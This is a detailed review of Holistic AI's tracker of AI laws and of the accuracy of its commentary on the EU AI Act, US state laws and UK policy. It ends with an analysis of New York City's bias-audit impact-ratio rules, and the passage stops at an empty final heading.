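# Holistic AI's regulatory tracking and policy commentary on AI laws

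## The company, its publications and its tracker of AI laws

Holistic AI sells software and audits for governing artificial intelligence (AI), runs a free online database of AI laws and publishes commentary on them. Its founders, Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, met at University College London in 2018, according to the International Curators Forum's *Emre Kazim*, a short profile. They started the company in 2020 and remain its joint chief executives. Holistic AI's *Our Foundation* lists offices in London and San Francisco, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a list of ethical AI platforms, puts the headquarters in California.

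The main product is a governance platform, software that organisations use to list their AI systems, assess the systems' risks and keep evidence of compliance. The company also sells audits, and packages for particular rules such as the EU AI Act and New York City's bias audit law. Much of this work is AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets set criteria, such as a law or a standard. The buyers are large organisations. Holistic AI (2026) names eBay, Unilever, the insurer MAPFRE, the drug maker GSK and the staffing company Allegis Group.

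Holistic AI covers regulation through its database of AI laws (the Holistic AI Tracker), a blog with explainers going back to at least July 2022, research papers, and a report each January on the state of AI regulation. The company earns money when clients feel a need to comply, and its commentary tends to encourage that feeling. For example, the Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are the uses and products the Act regulates most heavily without banning them. The next day Holistic AI published a post titled "The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't".

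Anyone who uses this material needs a few legal terms. A *bill* is a proposal before a legislature and is not binding. It becomes an *enacted law* once the legislature has passed it and, in most systems, a governor or head of state has signed it, though its duties may start months or years later. In the US, a *regulation* is a binding rule that an agency writes under powers granted by law. In the EU, it is a law that applies directly in every member state, and *AI Watch*, from the law firm White & Case, notes that the AI Act is a regulation in this sense. *Guidance* is official advice that is not binding. A *standard* is a technical specification from a standards body, voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory.

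### From Polaris to version 2.0

The Tracker was originally called Polaris. On a page marked 2024, Holistic AI described Polaris as a map-based guide to new and pending AI laws, lawsuits and incidents, and called it the "first-ever database" of such initiatives worldwide. The company later changed the name but kept the rest of the description almost the same.

Holistic AI then added the Feed, the part of the Tracker that carries articles by its policy team and outside contributors. Anyone with a free account could read the Feed, but free users got only a preview of the Atlas, which shows the Tracker's entries on a world map. The company invited those who wanted more to book a sales demonstration. It also used the Tracker's data in its Exposure Assessments, which corporate clients use to map the laws and events relevant to a planned use of AI in a particular region.

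The company launched version 2.0, which opened the Atlas to free accounts, at a Microsoft conference on 19 November 2024. Holistic AI (2024) described the Tracker as a companion to the paid platform that also works on its own. In the launch announcement, Michael Fetzer of the professional services firm Aon said the Tracker had saved "hundreds of hours of manual labor" and was more comprehensive than Aon's earlier approach. This is a customer's comparison with tracking laws by hand, so it is weak evidence of how complete or correct the entries are.

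The outside contributors give the Feed some breadth. Holistic AI's *AI Tracker Expert Community* lists company researchers in Turkey, Singapore, Brazil, Britain and the United States, along with people from the trade association techUK, the law firms Linklaters and CMS, and the French non-profit SaferAI. Not all of these contributors are independent of the company, since a CMS partner also endorsed the Tracker in the launch announcement.

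### What an entry is

The Atlas sorts its entries, which the company calls events, into eight categories. They differ greatly in legal force.

| Category | What an entry records | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Draft and enacted laws on AI | Nobody until enacted and in effect |
| Regulations | Requirements from regulatory bodies | Those within their scope, once final and in effect |
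| Guidance | Non-binding advice and national policies | Nobody |
| Standards | Specifications from standards bodies | Those whom a law or contract obliges |
| Investigations | Regulators' inquiries into suspected breaches | Nobody, until a decision follows |
| Legal actions | Lawsuits, class actions and complaints | Usually the parties, after a ruling or settlement |
| Penalties | Sanctions for breaking AI-related rules | The organisation that received the sanction |
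| Incidents | Events in which AI had a negative impact | Nobody |

Holistic AI's definition of an incident contradicts itself. The company first includes events with a negative impact "even if they did not cause actual harm", then defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes harm, whether reputational, financial, physical, psychological or environmental, or to human rights. Near misses fit only the first wording, so anyone using the Atlas to study how often AI goes wrong would have to decide whether each entry counts as an incident.

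The same case can also appear several times. A faulty system might be listed first as an incident, then as an investigation, then as a penalty, with a lawsuit alongside. The company's description of its method includes no rule for merging such entries. Separate entries may help someone following a single case, but they inflate the total.

The staff draw on congressional records, the Federal Register (the US government's daily journal of rules and notices) and legislatures' databases for legislation. For incidents, they rely on legal and news outlets. A reader can check an entry on a law against the official text, but the number of incidents recorded for a country depends partly on how much its press writes about AI and on whether the staff come across the articles.

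People write the summaries. Those for legislative measures cover whom the measure affects, how far it has progressed and when it will apply, and include links. For lawsuits and incidents, Holistic AI promises the facts, the organisation responsible and the effect of the harm. Users can suggest missing events, which staff review before adding. They can also follow an event and receive an alert when its status changes. This is probably the most useful feature for a compliance team, since a bill may make no progress for a year and then pass within a week.

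### Two rules for what gets in

The company has published two different rules for what its tracker includes. Under the older rule, which dates from Polaris and was kept after the change of name, staff added a development if they thought it had "important public safety or security implications". The later rule covers laws and regulations that place duties on AI or similar technology, including automated decision tools. It excludes measures that merely mention AI, such as the company's example of a federal savings plan that happens to involve AI applications.

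The later rule is better because an outsider can apply it. Two people reading the same bill would mostly agree on whether it imposes obligations, but could easily disagree on whether its implications for public safety are important. For example, a law against discrimination by hiring software plainly imposes obligations, but it concerns public safety only if "public safety" is read broadly. Holistic AI was covering hiring laws long before the rule changed, so the older wording probably never described the staff's work well.

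Neither rule fits the whole database, which includes categories for guidance and incidents. Guidance by definition imposes no obligations, and an incident is not a measure. The later rule can therefore apply only to the legislative and regulatory entries, and the company gives no comparable test for the rest. The company also does not say whether staff reviewed old entries when the rule changed, so a rise in the total after 2024 may partly reflect the new rule.

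A rule about measures "aimed at directly regulating AI" leaves out general laws that apply to AI anyway, a further gap that matters more in practice. White & Case list many such laws, including those on data protection, intellectual property, competition and financial regulation. A user who filters the Atlas for legislation is unlikely to find them. The Atlas includes them indirectly, through the lawsuits and penalties that arise under them, so a search for laws alone understates a company's legal exposure.

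### What the headline figures count

Holistic AI says the Tracker contains almost 3,000 events. The total includes statutes, bills, official guidance, court filings and news of incidents. Without a breakdown by category and status, it shows how much material the staff have gathered, but a company cannot use it to work out how many rules apply to them.

Kazim's figures from the November 2024 launch are narrower. He counted almost 500 AI laws "in progress", 200 of them at the US federal level, 83 lawsuits over generative AI, and about 100 penalties for AI systems in Europe. He repeated these figures in *How organisations can stay informed and compliant*, a technology magazine article that also recommends the paid platform.

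Of the 500 laws in progress, 200 were bills before the US Congress, where bills lapse when a Congress ends. That Congress ended on 3 January 2025, about six weeks after the announcement, so almost all of the 200 lapsed and their sponsors had to start again. By May 2026, Congress had still enacted little AI legislation. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from that month, includes many pending bills but only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent.

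American states pass more AI bills, but most of theirs fail too. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), followed 210 bills across 42 states in 2025. Only 20 of them, around 9%, became law or cleared the legislature in final form. FPF noted that other trackers had counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year. Its own count was about a fifth of that because it included only measures likely to create direct compliance duties for private companies.

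Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), another law firm's database, listed more than 160 enacted state AI laws in December 2025. Many are narrow, covering deepfakes, healthcare or the government's own use of AI, and a business may be subject to only a handful.

The other two launch figures also need careful reading. A lawsuit is an allegation until a court rules, so the count of 83 lawsuits doesn't show how many ended in findings against AI developers. None of the 100 European penalties can have been a fine under the AI Act, whose penalty provisions began to apply only in August 2025. They must have come under older laws, such as those on data protection. If anything, this strengthens the company's argument that existing law already applies to AI, but a reader who sees "AI laws" and "penalties" in adjoining sentences could easily assume that the penalties were imposed under AI laws.

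### A search, step by step

Suppose that an employer in Illinois wants to know which rules govern AI in hiring. Holistic AI documents filters for category, sector, status and place, down to individual US states, with a switch for including or excluding federal activity. The search would go like this:

1. Create a free account, open the Atlas and choose the United States, then Illinois.
2. Select the categories for legislation and regulations, and the sector for human resources technology.
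3. Filter by status for enacted measures, then repeat the search for pending ones and keep the two lists apart.
4. Run it once with federal activity excluded and once with it included, since an Illinois employer must obey federal law as well.
5. Open each entry, read the summary for scope and dates, and follow the link to the official text.

The most important result should be HB3773, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act. The governor signed it in August 2024, but it imposed no duties until it took effect on 1 January 2026. Holistic AI's summary in the Feed correctly stated the date, who the law covers (employers, employment agencies and labour organisations) and its two main prohibitions, which are using AI to discriminate and using AI without notification.

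The summary also describes the bill as one that "specifically addresses generative artificial intelligence", but the statute is broader, which is why the last step of the search is needed. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, and adds that the term includes generative AI. An employer that scores CVs with a conventional model and reads only the summary might wrongly conclude that the law doesn't cover the tool. The official text also forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups, which the summary omits, and requires the state's Department of Human Rights to write rules on notice. Those rules would come under regulations rather than legislation, so the second step of the search includes both categories.

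Polaris may omit older laws, because the company described it as covering "incoming and recent" legislation. Readers can check this by searching for a second Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which has applied since 2020 to employers who use AI to analyse recorded interviews. If it is missing, the list is only a starting point for research.

The tracker's documented filters go no narrower than states, so a user has to look under New York State for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

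### Other trackers

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, runs two trackers that overlap with Holistic AI's. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, by Simpson, Denney and colleagues, covers laws, policies and national strategies in a subset of jurisdictions, and its full content is available only to members. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, covers state bills that apply to private organisations across sectors. The IAPP explains in *US state AI legislation* that this scope excludes bills on decision-making systems in employment, so the tracker would be a poor fit for the Illinois search above.

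White & Case instead publishes an open article on each of 34 countries and international bodies. Unlike a list of events, an article by a lawyer can explain how a country's rules fit together. The AGORA database from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology may be better for researchers who want primary texts. *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026), a bulletin from the centre's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the database contains over 1,000 laws and policies, each with a detailed summary and the full text.

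| Tracker | Places | Content | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI | Worldwide, with US states shown separately | Laws, regulations, guidance and standards, plus lawsuits, investigations, penalties and incidents | Free account |
| Simpson and colleagues | A subset of jurisdictions | Laws, policies and strategies | Full content for members |
| White & Case | 34 countries and international bodies | An article on each | Open |
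| ETO | US and other countries | Laws and policies in full text | Open |

The Holistic AI Tracker differs from other trackers in the lower half of its list of categories. *AI Policy Tracker Tracker*, an independent online catalogue of such databases, identifies Holistic AI and the law firm Akin as the two that follow litigation and enforcement. It rates coverage of penalties and case outcomes as thin across all trackers. The Atlas is therefore a sensible first place to check whether anyone has sued or fined a company over a given use of AI, but an empty result there is only weak evidence that no one has.

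### Is it still up to date?

Public evidence does not show whether staff were still adding entries to the Atlas in late 2026. The company has described the Tracker as "growing daily", but in an undated text that still refers to the US government's AI Safety Institute, which was renamed in June 2025. The latest dated articles in the Feed's public listings are from January 2025. One of them, *AI regulation moving into 2025* (Hilliard, 2025), describes the Tracker as following developments "in real-time". By September 2026, AI Magazine was describing Hilliard as the company's former research lead for policy and governance.

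Other signs suggest that the company kept working on regulation, though more slowly. In January 2026, Holistic AI's *AI Regulation in 2026* credited the company's policy team with compiling that year's report. The blog's index of articles on regulation lists three posts from 2026, the last from July, compared with about thirty from 2023. The company had said it would move policy articles to the Feed and use the blog for enterprise guides, which explains some of the drop. None of this shows whether staff kept updating the Atlas, which they could have done without writing articles.

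Other trackers have outdated entries too. White & Case mention the Digital Omnibus of 2026 in the introduction to their index, but still describe the Council of Europe as "developing" an AI convention that opened for signature in September 2024. Holistic AI reported the opening in the Feed at the time. A user can quickly check whether the Atlas is current by opening its entry for the EU AI Act. If the entry still gives August 2026 rather than December 2027 as the start of the main duties for high-risk systems, nobody has revised it since the Omnibus, and the dates on less prominent laws deserve even less trust.

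## How accurate the explainers on EU, US and UK law are

Holistic AI's blog explains laws at greater length than the Tracker does, and readers don't need an account. Its index of posts on AI regulation lists 60 titles, almost half of them on American law. Hiring is the most common subject. Of the 58 posts that carry a date, 9 are from 2022, 31 from 2023, 10 from 2024, 5 from 2025 and 3 from 2026.

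These numbers are only a rough guide to the company's output. The index covers one category of the blog and omits, for example, the explainer on Colorado's AI law discussed below. Its dates can also be misleading. A guide to state hiring laws with "2026" in its title is dated 15 January 2024, and a post on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act is dated January 2025 but appears among posts from 2022 and 2023. The company seems to have updated the hiring guide without changing its date and redated the post on audits. Readers therefore can't tell from the index when anyone last checked a post against the law.

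The white papers are older. Holistic AI lists eight, published between November 2022 and October 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act.

The yearly report is more current. Holistic AI presented *State of AI Regulations in 2025* as an overview of jurisdictions, including the EU, the US, China, Brazil and South Korea. The 2026 edition, which a Chinese document-sharing site lists as Holistic AI's *2026年人工智能监管*, groups laws by sector instead. An employer can use the chapter on hiring, but someone who wants every rule in one country may have to look through several chapters. The company advises all readers to check the chapter on risk-based laws too, since laws like the EU AI Act apply across sectors. A copy from the company is safer to cite, because the file on the sharing site may be incomplete.

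### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The post of 28 July 2026 on the Digital Omnibus is a good test of accuracy because the company could have checked every statement against the final text.

The AI Act builds on the EU's product safety rules and sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, as Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or border control. It is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device or lift, that needs an independent assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The *provider*, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, must then manage its risks, document it, allow for human oversight and put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets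 the Act's requirements.

Article 50 adds four transparency duties, which can apply to systems that are not high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is being used on them. They must also label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

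Holistic AI got the new dates right. They match the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is the amendment itself, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
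| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| All other transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |

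Holistic AI also gave the correct date for each stage of the amendment's passage and the correct delay for listed uses, sixteen months. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo put the delay at seventeen months in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

### What the post got wrong

The post is less reliable on what the amendment changed. Holistic AI wrote that the amendment "left the transparency rules alone", but it gave providers of generative tools already on the market four extra months to add machine-readable marks (third row of the table). The company mentions this grace period further down as an exception, then omits it from the questions and answers at the end, where all four duties start on 2 August. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's alert, states more carefully that the amendment did not alter the *substance* of the transparency duties.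 The company's error concerns timing, but it applied to every generative tool on sale at the time.

Its second statement is harder to defend. The company wrote that the Act's governance model, its classification logic and the substance of its obligations were never "on the table". The European Union's text changed all three:

- **Substance:** Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, and need not guarantee any particular level.
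- **Classification:** AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that sends lifts to the busiest floors would probably fall outside the definition.
- **Governance:** The Commission's AI Office became the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also became the sole supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms.

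Holistic AI denied that any such changes were at stake, then a few lines later reported a softer literacy duty and a wider role for the AI Office.

Holistic AI's post gave machinery as an example of a product whose high-risk duties start in August 2028. It missed that the amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply, and required the Commission to write equivalent rules into the EU's separate machinery regulation by the same date. A manufacturer relying on the post would have the right date but would prepare under the AI Act instead of the machinery regulation. *All Eyes on AI* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, had already described the change in its coverage of the 7 May political agreement.

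These mistakes matter less to an employer or a bank, because their systems mostly come under Annex III, where the core duties are almost unchanged. Raposo, writing in Verfassungsblog, called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

The post's advice on transparency is less reliable for companies that buy their AI. Holistic AI wrote that readers must follow the rules "whether you built the AI system or bought it", but that is true only of duties that fall on deployers. The duties to disclose a chatbot and to mark generated content fall on providers, so a shop that uses another firm's chatbot under that firm's brand has neither duty. The shop would become a provider if it had a chatbot built and offered it under its own name. A business that generates advertising copy has to label it only if the text informs the public on a matter of public interest. Holistic AI also argued that the August deadline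 affected more businesses than the deadline that moved. This may well be true, but it gave no figures, and many businesses that use its examples, customer-facing chatbots and marketing content, have no duty under Article 50.

The post also gives the maximum fines as a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, "whichever figure is higher". For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps.

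Holistic AI also left out the Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, which were published on 20 July, eight days before the post, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission intends them to shape enforcement. Holistic AI mentioned the voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content and correctly called it optional. However, the code carries more weight than "optional" suggests, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, formally judged it adequate for showing compliance, as Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* explains. Following the code is good evidence of compliance but not a guarantee, because under the amendment such codes create no legal presumption of compliance.

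### Brazil and the US executive order

Holistic AI's overview of 19 January 2026 lists Brazil among the countries that have "passed" risk-based AI laws. Brazil's Senate had approved an AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house had yet to vote on it. Holistic AI may have meant only the Senate vote, but it put Brazil in the same sentence as South Korea, where the law was about to take effect. A reader planning a budget could have set money aside for duties that didn't exist. *Where AI Regulation Is Heading in 2026*, from the competing software vendor OneTrust, correctly describes the rights that Brazilians would gain from the bill "if enacted".

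In the same post, the company wrote that President Trump had signed an executive order "to block" state AI laws that conflict with national policy, and then referred to a bill against "Trump's blocking". This fairly describes the president's aim, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states. *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, a briefing from the British research institute BISI, treats the funding threat as a real source of pressure.

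Later events confirm that the state laws remained in force. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard that would override them, Wilson Sonsini reported, which would have been unnecessary if the order had already done so. States also kept passing laws. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) describes new laws in Colorado and Connecticut that require employers to tell job applicants when they use automated decision tools. An employer who took "block" literally could have stopped complying with laws that still applied.

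### Colorado, California and the UK

Holistic AI's page on SB 205, Colorado's 2024 law on AI and discrimination, shows how quickly an explainer can go out of date. The page gave a start date of 1 February 2026, which was correct when the law passed. The legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026 in August 2025, according to *Navigating the New Landscape* (2026), a guide to workplace AI rules, but a copy of the page from September 2025 still had the old date. In May 2026 a new law, SB 189, replaced the duties in SB 205 with a lighter framework that doesn't require risk management programmes or annual impact assessments, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). Readers can check whether the page now mentions SB 189 before using it.

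The Colorado page also contained an error unrelated to its age. Holistic AI wrote that the use of high-risk AI "on behalf of private entities" does not count as algorithmic discrimination, citing Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The exception in Title II is for private clubs and other establishments that are not open to the public. Read literally, this wording would exempt almost every business in the state, though elsewhere the page correctly describes the law as applying to any developer or deployer doing business there.

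The company did better on California. In a post of 1 September 2025, it warned employers about new rules on automated decisions in employment, and Cooley's *How Employers Should Reshape AI Use as Laws Evolve* (2025) confirms that the rules took effect a month later, on 1 October.

The problem with the two general UK explainers in the Holistic AI index is their age, as they date from July 2022 and July 2023. Their titles describe a "pro-innovation" framework and a move "from guidance to strategies". That outline still broadly holds, because in late 2026 the UK had no general AI law and relied on existing regulators to apply principles. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes AI minister Kanishka Narayan as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

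But the government has since acted in narrower areas, which the older explainers could not have covered. Wilson Sonsini lists a power, granted in April 2026, to bring generative AI services under the Online Safety Act, and regulations from May that require the data protection regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code won't be binding, but courts will have to take it into account where relevant. Creating intimate images of a person with AI is also now a criminal offence. Holistic AI's January 2026 overview noted that the UK was acting on harmful deepfakes, so its newer posts partly cover these changes.

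### The argument for starting early

Holistic AI gives companies much the same advice about all these laws, which is to build AI governance before the rules settle. In January 2026 it warned them not to pause on the "off chance" that lawmakers would revoke, simplify or delay a law. Within seven months the EU had delayed its high-risk rules and Colorado had replaced its AI law, so the chance was evidently higher than the company had suggested.

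Holistic AI's best reason for an early start is that compliance work takes a long time. A provider of a high-risk system has to set up risk management, write technical documentation and collect evidence over the system's life, and Holistic AI argued in July that none of this can be done in a single quarter. It also pointed out in January that existing laws apply to AI whatever happens to the new ones. Cooley makes the same point about the US, where federal employment law, including the ban on age discrimination, still covers automated tools.

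The company's third reason, that other countries are still legislating and their requirements converge, is weaker. Holistic AI found that risk-based laws commonly require impact assessments, data controls, human oversight and documentation. But BISI concluded that multinationals cannot build a single compliance programme, because the rules and penalties differ too much between the EU, the US and China. American states also differ from one another. MultiState found that Colorado and Connecticut chose disclosure over bias audits and risk assessments, while California's privacy agency now requires risk assessments before businesses use AI in hiring.

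Another argument for starting early doesn't depend on regulators. Sharma's *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* argues that many AI vendors will first face the Act when a customer asks for evidence about their system. Contract renewals don't move when the EU changes a deadline. Sharma founded a consultancy and so also has a commercial interest, but a vendor can easily test this claim by looking at the questionnaires its customers already send.

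The main argument for waiting is that the technical standards are missing. Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", a hard shell of law around softer technical standards. A provider can show compliance by following harmonised European standards, but Raposo wrote in Verfassungsblog in September 2026 that the standards bodies were still working on them. The European Union gave this delay as a reason for moving the deadline, since complying without the standards risked costing significantly more. Holistic AI acknowledged in July that the standards weren't ready, but treated this as a reason to begin. A provider that writes its full technical file now has to guess what the standards will require, and may have to pay to redo it. Waiting is also risky, because Raposo warns that the standards could still be missing in December 2027.

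Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, so some companies may never need the full file. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Holistic AI left out this exemption and wrongly told readers there was "no version of the timeline" in which the high-risk obligations disappear. Many AI products change often enough that the exemption won't last, but a company should find out whether it qualifies before paying for a conformity assessment.

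It therefore makes sense to separate general compliance work from documents written for one statute. An inventory of AI systems, a record of what each one is used to decide and a test for unlawful discrimination are useful under existing law and would remain useful after most amendments. Statute-specific documents are riskier. Annual impact assessments prepared solely for Colorado, for example, would have lost much of their value when the state dropped the requirement.

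Holistic AI has a commercial reason not to draw this line, because it sells software for both kinds of work. The July post ends with an advertisement for its EU AI Act product, and the Colorado page ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. In the July post, the company tells readers that the work takes too long to put off, then promises that its platform will turn months of a governance team's effort into a repeatable process that keeps up with changing rules and dates. If the product works that well, its customers can start later than the company recommends.

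## The company's critique of New York City's bias audit rules

Holistic AI has also tried to change New York City's Local Law 144, one of the laws it explains and sells services for. The 2021 law requires employers and employment agencies that use automated employment decision tools to have them independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about a tool at least ten business days before using it.

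The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules. It published a first draft in September 2022, a revised draft in December 2022 and the final rules in April 2023. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, six months later than the city had planned.

### The impact ratio

An audit compares how a tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most selected group to get its impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98.

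Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method may be discriminating and needs a closer look. The threshold has little scientific basis. In a comment on the first draft of the rules, collected in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), algorithm auditor Jiahao Chen traced it to a 1971 meeting in California where one camp wanted 70% and another 90%.

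Local Law 144 does not impose the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. In one of the city's examples, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, but might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

Impact ratios are also unreliable for small groups. In the city's example of a tool that selects candidates, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women, and it is based on 7 selections from 17 applicants. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

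### From the mean to the median

Many hiring tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it. The city proposed two formulas for these tools, one after the other:

- **First draft:** impact ratio = the group's mean score ÷ the mean score of the highest-scoring group.
- **Revised draft and final rules:** impact ratio = the share of the group that scores above the median for all candidates ÷ the same share for the group in which it is highest.

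The mean is easy to manipulate, as Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits*, an explainer from January 2023, shows. Suppose that two groups average 20 and 30 points, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If the vendor adds 30 points to everyone's score, the averages become 50 and 60 and the ratio rises to 0.83, though no candidate has moved up or down the ranking. A very high score for one person in a small group can have a similar effect. (The explainer gets a division wrong here, giving 20/26 as 0.69 instead of 0.77, but both figures are below 0.8.)

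The median formula resists both tricks, and Holistic AI called it "a notable improvement".

### What the median misses

The company's researchers still thought the median formula could hide bias. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that the formula tests a tool at only one cutoff, the score that half of all candidates exceed. Most employers choose a different cutoff, and the groups may fare very differently at that cutoff.

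One of their examples uses two equally large groups whose scores follow normal distributions with a mean of 50. The standard deviation is 6 in the narrow group and 14 in the wide group, so more of the wide group's scores are very high or very low. Both groups have the same mean, and half of each group scores above the overall median of 50. Both of the city's formulas therefore give a perfect ratio of 1. The pass rates at other cutoffs are much less equal:

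| Cutoff | Narrow group passing | Wide group passing | Impact ratio for the group that does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 87.8% | 69.1% | 0.79 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 55 | 20.2% | 36.0% | 0.56 |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20 |

A low cutoff favours the narrow group and a high cutoff favours the wide group. At a cutoff of 60, about one candidate in seven passes and the ratio is only 0.20.

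High cutoffs are common. NYU Langone Health told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 for each position. A tool that only decides who gets an interview would pass more than one in 29 applicants, but probably far fewer than half.

Filippi and colleagues proposed two metrics that cover every cutoff. Let *p* be the share of all candidates that a cutoff rejects, and let *R(p)* be a group's impact ratio at that cutoff.

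- **Average impact ratio** (AucDI in the paper): the average of *R(p)* as *p* goes from 0 to 1, or ∫*R(p)*d*p*.
- **Share of fair cutoffs** (PfDI): the proportion of values of *p* for which *R(p)* is at least 0.8.

A tool that gives every group the same distribution of scores gets 1 on both metrics. In the example above, the narrow group gets about 0.74 for the average and 0.61 for the share, so both would fall below a warning threshold of 0.8. An auditor who roughly knows how many candidates an employer rejects can also give more weight to the cutoffs near that point.

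### The test on real candidates

Filippi and colleagues then used data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cutoff. They compared the median formula with the impact ratio at that cutoff for each model, by gender and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons in all. In each, they looked for groups that fell below 0.8 on one measure but not the other.

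They found such a disagreement in 4 of the 20 settings, all involving ethnicity. In three of the four, only the real cutoff showed bias.

| Model and group | Median formula | Real cutoff | Average impact ratio | Share of fair cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Model 2, Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
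| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

These results support the objection only modestly. For model 1, the two ratios are almost the same but fall on either side of 0.8. For model 3, the median formula missed the group in the table but gave Black candidates a ratio of 0.72, so an audit would have flagged the model anyway. Only model 5 would have shown no ratio below 0.8 in an official audit while clearly falling below 0.8 in use. The researchers gave no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the gaps.

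However, this was an easy test for the median formula. The real cutoff was in the middle of the scale, and the researchers had expected little difference between the two calculations. The difference might well have been larger for a company that passed only its top tenth of candidates.

The proposed replacements also had mixed results. The average impact ratio stayed above 0.8 for the affected groups in models 3 and 5, so it missed both of the clearer cases. The share of fair cutoffs flagged both, but it was also only 0.50 for Asian candidates under model 2, where their impact ratio at the real cutoff was 0.91. This is probably partly because a small gap in pass rates can produce a low impact ratio when few people pass. Fred Oswald of Rice University told DCWP that pass rates of 1.5% and 2% break the four-fifths rule, while rates of 76% and 95% do not.

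Filippi and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They chose 0.8 as the warning level for their own metrics and said it needed more study. They also gave every cutoff equal weight, though they expected better results from weights that reflected how many candidates an employer rejects. They recommended testing the tool at the employer's own cutoff instead if it has a fixed one. Where no cutoff exists, they preferred several metrics to one, and suggested comparing the groups' rankings or running a statistical test on their whole score distributions. Their own metrics compare only outcomes, so none can show whether a score predicts how well someone would do the job.

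The city's rules partly address this. If the tool itself applies the cutoff, it is selecting candidates, so the auditor must use the actual selection rates. The median formula applies when recruiters receive scores and use them as they like. Even then, the rules set only the minimum for an audit, so an auditor can report more.

A single formula also has advantages. The rules let several employers share one audit of the same tool, even though they may use different cutoffs. The median gives them a common test and makes audits easier to compare. A better compromise might be to publish the impact ratios for the top 50%, 30% and 10% of candidates. This would keep the audits comparable and would have exposed the problem in the worked example.

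### Whether the company influenced the rules

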